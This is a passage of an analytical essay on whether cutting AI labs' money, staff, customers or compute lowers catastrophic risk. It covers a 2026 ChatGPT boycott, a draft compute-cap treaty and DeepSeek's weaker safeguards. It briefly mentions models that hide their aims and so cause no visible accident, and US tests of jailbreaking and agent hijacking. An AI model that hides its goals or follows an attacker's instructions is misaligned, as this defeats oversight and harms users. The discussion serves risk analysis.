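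It fits the second premise better, though replacing Musk's money took time. Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman raised about $50 million from other donors, and Microsoft's first billion came 17 months after Musk left the board. Microsoft's chief technology officer said most people there were still very sceptical. Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech told the Associated Press that AI was a risky investment in those years but is now an ordinary one, like building a factory for a car that people already want. A backer who withdrew in 2018 therefore had a much better chance of slowing a lab than one who withdraws today. If several of OpenAI's donors had left together then, it might have run out of money before Microsoft decided to invest.

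### Safety staff who had already lost

OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024, including both leaders of the Superalignment team, which it then dissolved. Rosie Campbell, another safety employee, testified at the 2026 trial that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News.

The order of events matters for the third premise. In Campbell's case, the lab dissolved the teams before the resignation, so the resignation can't have caused the loss. People are most likely to resign over safety once the lab has stopped giving them what they ask for, which is also when the lab loses least if they leave. The departure of the Superalignment leaders is harder to interpret. They may have had little influence left by May 2024, or the team may have survived that long only because they were there.

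A seat on the board did not guarantee influence either. In 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to remove Altman as chief executive. Former directors testified that they did so because of a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, so the dispute was not simply about safety. Employees had no legal power to reverse the decision, but they protested against it, and he returned five days later on condition that the old board left.

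This suggests that safety-minded people have influence mainly when many of their colleagues would side with them, and that the number who withdraw matters more than their share of the staff would indicate. A lab can replace 25 people within months, and may barely be affected if they leave one at a time, but it can't quickly replace 500 who leave together. A credible threat to leave from that many people can therefore influence the lab too.

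People who leave a lab usually keep working elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. after he left, so his departure moved a safety researcher and helped create another well-funded lab. Other former staff can speak more freely than they could as employees. Campbell's testimony is public partly because she had left, but she could not have given it without having worked there.

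### The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

The best-measured withdrawal of 2026 is QuitGPT, a customer boycott that dozens of young left-leaning activists launched in late January to urge people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. They objected on political grounds, because OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting Donald Trump, and because the US immigration agency was using a ChatGPT-powered tool to screen job applicants. By mid-February just over 17,000 people had signed up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

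The campaign grew at the end of February because of a different withdrawal. Anthropic had asked the US Defense Department to guarantee that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. OpenAI said its contract included technical safeguards against abuse. Such a quick replacement is a difficult example for anyone who doubts the second premise.

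Customers reacted quickly. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, US users deleted ChatGPT from their phones at almost four times the previous day's rate. New downloads fell by 13 percent that day and by another 5 percent on Sunday. Claude's downloads rose by 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by Monday Claude was the most popular app on all US phones.

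These are large changes in small daily numbers. QuitGPT claimed in early March that more than 2.5 million people had taken part, but this total included people who had only pledged to stop or shared the news online. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 2.5 million had left, OpenAI would have lost under 0.3 percent of them. If each had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or $600 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about twice that yearly amount for one month of compute.

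The true loss was surely smaller, and some departures may have saved OpenAI money, since free ChatGPT users still take up computing power. Sensor Tower's figures cover only a few days of downloads and uninstalls, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI delayed or scaled down any training as a result.

The boycott also moved customers from one leading lab to another. That hardly lowers *p*, and whether it lowers *q* depends on which lab is more careful about misalignment. The boycotters chose between the labs based on surveillance, weapons and party politics, and a lab can be scrupulous about its military contracts and still make mistakes in alignment. Also, if the customers who would pay more for a safer product all leave a lab, it has less reason to make its product safer.

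Even so, a boycott can do some good without making a lab noticeably poorer. Anthropic lost a government customer by refusing the department's terms, and the public rewarded it within a day. Managers at other labs will have seen this, and the next one to refuse a customer may expect the public to make up for some of the loss. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company but that a large enough one can pressure it. To affect the risk of a misaligned system, customers would have to make a demand about that risk, such as letting outside assessors talk freely to staff, and be willing to come back once the lab met it.

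### The argument that safety work inside labs does harm

All three premises assume that a lab is safer with careful people in it. Some people who worry about AI catastrophe think the reverse. In their view, safety staff raise a lab's *perceived* safety more than its actual safety, and the lab benefits from the difference in three ways. It recruits idealistic engineers, some of whom will work on making models more capable. It reassures customers. It can also tell politicians that limits are unnecessary because responsible experts are already working on the problem. A sincere, capable safety researcher may serve these purposes better than a cynical one.

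Critics on this side compare AI with older industries, where engineers make a machine safe by first limiting what it is for and who may use it. AI labs build systems for everyone to use for everything, then ask a safety team to make that acceptable. If the team cannot keep up with development, its role is close to ceremonial. These critics would rather the lab had no such team and the public could see plainly what the lab was doing.

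The reaction to Anthropic's refusal gives the argument some support, since a reputation for principle brought in customers at once. It is harder to observe how much safety staff weaken the case for outside limits, but we can calculate how much they would have to weaken it to do harm overall. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and a safety team lowers *q* from 0.25 to 0.20, which reduces the risk from 0.15 to 0.12. Suppose also that, without the team, a government has a 50 percent chance of passing a law that halves the risk. The expected risk without the team is then 0.1125. The team does harm overall only if its presence reassures politicians enough to cut the chance of the law from 50 percent to below 12.5 percent.

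If the team lowers *q* only from 0.21 to 0.20, it does harm once the chance of the law drops below 42.5 percent, which takes only a little reassurance. These figures are invented. The argument is therefore strong against safety work that achieves little and is mostly for show, but weak against work that substantially reduces the danger. It also depends on safety staff being reassuring, and a team that publishes alarming results about its own lab's models could make a law more likely.

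A related argument is that better safety research could put a more reckless lab ahead, because unless the law required the new safeguards, only careful labs would take on the burden of using them. This would happen only if the burden were large, and the natural remedy is to make every lab use the safeguards, which is possible only if someone has already developed them.

### Judging safety work by how others respond

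An essay posted in September 2026 gives a more general reason to doubt the value of some safety work, which is that other people adjust to it. Its first point is that a company can spend less on safety when donors fund the work. A company spends on safety for commercial reasons until more work would cost it more than it gains. Suppose it would stop at 100 units of work, and outside donors pay for 20 units of the kind it wanted. The company can now stop at 80, so the total is still 100 and the donors have mostly saved the company money.

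The essay's second point is that visible accidents, which it calls warning signs, make companies, governments and the public more aware of the danger, and they respond with more safety work and perhaps with laws. Safety work that prevents small accidents also prevents this response. On this view, OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind what its models required, the Hugging Face break-in exposed the gap, and companies then had a stronger commercial reason to spend more on safety. Work that only keeps such incidents out of sight may do no good in the long run, or even slight harm, because the accident that alarms everyone comes later, when systems are more capable.

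Neither point applies to all safety work. Political advocacy, research too ambitious for any company to pay for, and research into how countries could check that others are keeping a treaty do not replace company spending. The second point also stops applying once an AI system is able to take control, because the next accident may then be impossible to recover from, and good monitoring inside labs becomes very important. According to the essay, nobody knows when that will be, and it could be soon.

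This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone acting on the second point. A safety researcher who lets small accidents happen in the hope of a useful scare has to be right about what the system can do, and labs' own tests may not show this. The accidents also hurt people outside the lab, as Hugging Face found. And they reveal only some of the danger, since a model that hides its aims may cause no visible accident.

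If a lab aims for a certain amount of safety work, it will respond to resignations by hiring. Joining its safety team then adds less work than it seems to, and leaving takes less away. Staff changes mainly affect the quality of the work. The essay does not advise people to leave labs. It argues that it is important for people who care about preventing catastrophe to do this work, because others might aim for good scores on whatever the lab measures and could cover up problems in ways that produce deceptive models.

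### What happens if careful people stay away

The usual reply to this line of argument is that the labs will exist anyway. If fewer people who worry about catastrophe join or found them, a smaller fraction of their staff will care about it. Staff who care are the ones who press for hiring alignment researchers, so the labs will hire fewer of them too. This matters most if governments and donors do not pay for enough alignment research elsewhere, and if the research needs the labs' newest models, which is disputed. Even on this view, a lab that careful people avoid will probably advance a little more slowly, which is a point for the other side.

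Defenders of working inside a lab add that capability researchers may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch with someone who is worried about it, and that it helps to have the right people already there if the lab's internal politics change. Employees can also report reckless behaviour that outsiders would never see. Critics answer that very few have done so, and ask what safety staff are waiting for if the practices they know about are not yet bad enough. Staff who wait for clear proof of a danger to humanity before speaking up may get it too late.

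Some of the disagreement is about the past. Many people are confident that the world would be safer if the leading labs, especially OpenAI, had never existed. They may be right, and that would be a good argument against founding a new lab. But it does not show that a safety researcher should leave an existing lab, which can hire someone else next month.

Whether a safety-minded employee should stay depends on what they work on, whether the lab has changed a decision because of them, who would replace them, and whether years among enthusiastic colleagues have changed their views in ways they would once have rejected. A researcher has a strong case for staying if the lab follows their advice and their likely successor cares less about safety. A researcher whose team exists mainly for publicity has little to lose by resigning, and can do more good by publicly explaining why than by leaving quietly.

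## Limits on compute for every lab

When customers or staff leave one lab, its rivals can take them on. A compute limit on every lab would prevent this, as long as it was enforced everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China stopped together but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

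### What governments could limit

A cap on training runs limits how many calculations a developer may use to make one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a large training run takes trillions of trillions of them. A lab under such a cap keeps all its chips and can use them to serve customers, run many small experiments, or let its existing models work longer on each question. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more compute when they answer, so a cap that covers only pre-training would miss much of that improvement.

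A cap on research compute is stricter because it covers all of a lab's experiments, however small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two ways to impose one. A regulator could limit how many computing operations each developer may run per month, or how much hardware each developer may own, for instance five Nvidia H100 chips.

Governments could also limit how many AI chips factories make. This would slow the growth of everything labs do with chips, including safety work and serving customers. Export controls stop companies from selling chips to certain countries. Labs in other countries can still grow, so these controls are more like a cut to one lab than a worldwide cap.

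### Why a cap might work better than other cuts

A worldwide cap on the size of training runs could slow capability gains without taking resources from safety teams. A lab that isn't allowed to start a bigger run has spare chips, which its safety researchers can use to study the models it already has. If a cap lowered *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 and left *q* at 0.20, the risk in the earlier example would fall from 0.12 to 0.08. If the extra time and chips also improved safety research, *q* would fall too.

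This assumes that labs can still pay their bills. Investors who value a lab for its future models might leave as soon as a cap became law, and the lab would then be short of money even if it had idle chips. Governments that want the safety work to continue might have to pay for some of it.

A cap also reduces the number of people who could build a powerful system, because anyone who wanted to break the cap would need thousands of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that spending on compute has reliably produced more capable models. The AI pioneer Rich Sutton argued that this is an old pattern, and that simple methods with more compute repeatedly outperformed systems in which researchers tried to build human knowledge by hand.

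Chips are also much easier to count than ideas. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for these chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the machines TSMC needs to do this. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find ones with 10,000. The researchers are less sure about data centres with 1,000 chips, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

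### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Earlier proposals include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft is more detailed, and its main limits on training are as follows.

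| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These strict limits would let people go on using models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but not train new ones like them. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download.

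To enforce the limits, governments would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and register it within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in facilities open to inspectors. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A small group with unregistered chips could therefore do a little unapproved training but could not easily reach the banned level.

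The US and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto changes. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members would first impose sanctions and could then turn to sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

The draft would allow a fair amount of safety research. Its technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP. The ban on research covers methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, better AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities, but not interpretability or testing. Later, countries would put their resources into alignment and other problems they need to solve before building superintelligence. They might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on which methods work.

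Alignment training would be harder to accommodate under the rules, because officials would have to decide whether a new scoring method for reinforcement learning was safety research or banned capability research. Even if they allowed it, developers could not use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the approved list. Safety researchers would also have no new frontier models to study, which would hinder only those whose work needs them.

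Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, the US would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They reply that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power to abuse. Scher and colleagues also accept that no government is ready to sign.

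The draft is already out of date in one respect. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, its authors did not think that existing models could do much to advance AI research. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the lab's research and development. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of AI development, governments must control how labs run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspections. A government adopting the draft now would probably need to add such controls. Without them, labs could keep to the training cap while using thousands of agents to find ways to train more capable models within it.

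### Better methods under a fixed cap

A cap on training compute holds capability down only if methods improve slowly. Researchers call the combined effect of compute and methods "effective compute", a term that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to reach the same result, a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method achieves as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one.

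Labs also need compute to find better methods, so a cap on research compute might slow that work too. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, tried to estimate by how much. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each, he estimated from the paper that introduced it how much compute the experiments used and the capacity of their hardware. He then counted how many would have been possible under various caps.

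Even very strict caps on compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in AI methods. This is true both of a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and of a cap on hardware at eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

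His count leaves out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and later work to check that an innovation still helps in larger models. Including these would make a cap look more effective. But researchers with less compute would also waste less of it, by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner, and accounting for that would make a cap look less effective. The count also omits post-training and the private methods of labs like OpenAI and Anthropic.

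Barnett's count also gives every innovation the same weight, although a few matter far more than the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Barnett estimates that the inventors of the transformer used only one machine with eight chips and 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. A treaty that limited only compute would have let them go ahead, which is a good reason for the draft to ban some research as well.

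However, the benefits of an innovation may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that over a decade, methods became about 3,360 times as efficient for large training runs, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for tiny ones of 10^16 FLOP. Researchers under a strict compute cap might therefore invent something as important as the transformer without discovering how much it helps at larger scales.

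Large experiments may also become more necessary. Among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount of compute, the typical amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues until 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation in this group to require 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might then slow progress.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, so methods became nearly three times as efficient each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with an estimate based on the falling cost of running open models that score equally well on a set of hard science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that estimate is a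 gain of 3.2 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 6.8.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, 16× to 60× per year from 2023 to 2025. It includes post-training and measures how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match results others had already achieved. Catching up is easier than going first, and newer models may look better than they are if their developers tuned them to the tests. Under a worldwide cap, developers would also soon run out of more advanced models to catch up with. The high figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast capped labs would advance at the frontier, though a better one to how soon a smaller group could match the best existing models.

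Other estimation methods do not settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures how much capability rose each year among models with similar training budgets, which is close to what we would need to know about a cap. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, a sixteenfold spread. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data. If so, a ban on research into training algorithms would miss the main cause unless it also covered data. The MIRI draft does include data selection and generation among the methods it regulates.

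The table shows why the rate matters. Its last column gives the time before a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a run a hundred times larger (10^26 FLOP) that uses today's methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute over three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is worth 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 2.5 times | 15 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
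| 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 years |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 1.7 years |

The first row is the rate implied by a twentyfold gain over a decade. At that rate, a cap would work for a long time, but with a tenfold gain each year, a government would have to lower it repeatedly to keep capability steady. As the cap fell, smaller and smaller clusters could exceed it. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor those.

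AI agents could make methods improve faster still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve software, and the better software produces better AI systems. If this loop accelerates, AI could become extremely capable very quickly without new hardware. Agents still need chips to run and to test their ideas, so a cap on research compute might slow the loop, but a cap on the size of training runs might barely affect it.

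### What happens when a cap ends

An overhang builds up if a cap stops labs from fully using improvements in hardware or methods. Suppose a cap fixes the size of the largest training run for three years, and methods become three times as efficient each year. A capped lab's effective compute then grows 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3). If labs without the cap would also have used five times as much training compute each year, their effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold in three years.

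The cap has held back growth by a factor of 125 (5 × 5 × 5). If factories kept making chips at the old pace and a lab could gather enough of them for one run, lifting the cap could allow a jump of up to 125-fold at once. That is about 21 months of progress at the uncapped rate of 15 times a year.

Even then, the lab would only reach the same 3,375-fold increase that it would have reached by that date without the cap. The world would have had three years with weaker systems and three more years of safety research. In this example, the overhang cancels much of the delay but does not make AI more capable than it would have been without the cap.

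But the jump can be dangerous. Under the cap, safety researchers spend three years on models at the 27-fold level and then face one far beyond anything they have tested. If their results don't carry over to it, some of that work is wasted. Without the cap, they would have seen a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and could have corrected their mistakes along the way. The jump could be even larger if researchers had invented a method under the cap that nobody had tried at scale.

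The cap may also leave several labs almost level when it ends, because followers can catch up with a leader that isn't allowed to train anything bigger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, labs take the fewest precautions when the race is this close. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more encouraging, since level firms are the ones that can pause together.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually. They could allow runs five times as large, test the resulting models, and raise the cap again only if the tests went well. Three such steps would allow the 125-fold increase. This works if governments choose when to end the cap, but not if the cap collapses because a powerful country withdraws.

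In that case, events could move very fast. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 chips, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours to perform 10^24 operations and about 12 days for 10^26, though such a large cluster would be less efficient in practice. To prevent this, the draft would require a withdrawing country to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to race might do neither. Scher and colleagues mention that the US and China could also install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips.

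### Limiting chip production

Limiting the number of chips is the simplest way to address the worry about overhang. If governments let the stock of AI compute grow by only 10 percent a year, it would be 1.33 times as large after three years. Lifting the cap on training could then release only a little extra compute from new chips, instead of a 125-fold increase. The MIRI draft allows for such a limit, since factories could replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The ban on research into more efficient chips would stop labs from getting much more compute out of the same number of chips.

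Some overhang would remain, because existing chips can do more than a strict cap permits. If a lab has enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and the cap is 10^24, lifting the cap allows a run a hundred times larger, even without new chips. Labs could also move chips from serving customers to training. Governments could reduce this overhang by setting the cap close to the size of the largest existing runs, but a higher cap allows more dangerous models in the meantime. Destroying the chips would remove the overhang. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled both chips and factories. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they expect inspections to work well enough.

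On its own, a limit on chip production would be a blunt way to make AI safer. It would take years to slow the largest training runs, since labs could keep concentrating the chips they already have on those runs. It would also make chips more expensive for everyone, including safety researchers. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, whether more expensive compute makes identical labs safer depends on how quickly the need for safety work grows with performance. A production limit is therefore most useful alongside a cap on training, which lets safety teams use chips that would otherwise have gone to bigger models.

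### Export controls

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for several years. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the US has about ten times as much AI compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. The essay also cites projections by the Institute for Progress that in 2026 the US would add 31 times as much compute as China if there were no smuggling, about 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if the US allowed sales of advanced chips. The effect of the controls therefore depends heavily on enforcement, and the responsible US agency can spend about $50 million a year on it.

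Controls on a country that is behind do little to directly delay the first powerful system. They may still reduce the risk if the leading labs use their longer lead to be more careful, but the controls don't require this, and US labs also race against each other. Barnett doubts that the controls slow the discovery of better methods in China, because Chinese labs already have enough hardware for the experiments. China is also trying to catch up in making its own chips, which will probably take about ten years, according to the essay. If it succeeds, the controls will be much less effective.

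### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known lab working under export controls. According to the essay, it and other Chinese labs have trained their models mainly on American chips that they stockpiled before the controls or that smugglers brought in afterwards. DeepSeek-V3 was still among the most capable open models when it came out. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations he catalogued for the model, though he notes that developers are more likely to cite their own work. This supports one premise of the case against cutting resources, that a lab short of them can still build highly capable models.

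Barnett thinks it plausible that strict limits would push researchers towards innovations that need less compute, and people often say that scarcity made DeepSeek unusually efficient. The essay argues against both views, because American researchers also have strong reasons to save compute and Chinese models appear to use it no more efficiently than American ones. According to the essay, most claims to the contrary come from mistakes in counting chips. If the essay is right, DeepSeek stayed close to the frontier mostly because good methods spread quickly between countries and because it had more chips than people assumed.

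DeepSeek's safeguards did worse than those of American models in US government tests. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government centre, published a comparison of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models, which CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that they were far more vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse, and to hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. They also repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese Communist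 Party four times as often as the American models did.

CAISI had a reason to choose tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. Its evaluation called Chinese models "adversary AI" and followed a request in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). That does not make the test results wrong, but they describe DeepSeek's models of 2025, and the company may have improved its safeguards since.

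Even if the results are accurate, we can't conclude that a shortage of compute caused them. State censorship better explains the political claims, since it applies to Chinese labs however many chips they have. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and remove their safeguards, so DeepSeek gains less from strong safeguards than a lab that keeps control of its models. DeepSeek's managers may also care less about these risks, and might have spent extra chips on a more capable model.

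Scarcity could still have played some part. The essay estimates that a large American lab might spend $25 million on testing a model for its most dangerous abilities, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. For a lab that spent only $50 million on training, the same tests would cost half as much as the training itself. But training a model to refuse a harmful request, or to ignore an attacker's instructions, can cost much less, and a lab that can build a frontier-level model can presumably afford some of it.

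We would learn more by comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B than with an average of all the American models. Their developers used similar amounts of training compute (about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP) and released both for anyone to download. If gpt-oss resisted attacks much better, neither training compute nor open release could explain the difference, but OpenAI's larger safety staff, its greater supply of chips for testing, or its priorities could. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same lab before and after it lost access to chips, and see whether its safety work shrank faster than its other work.
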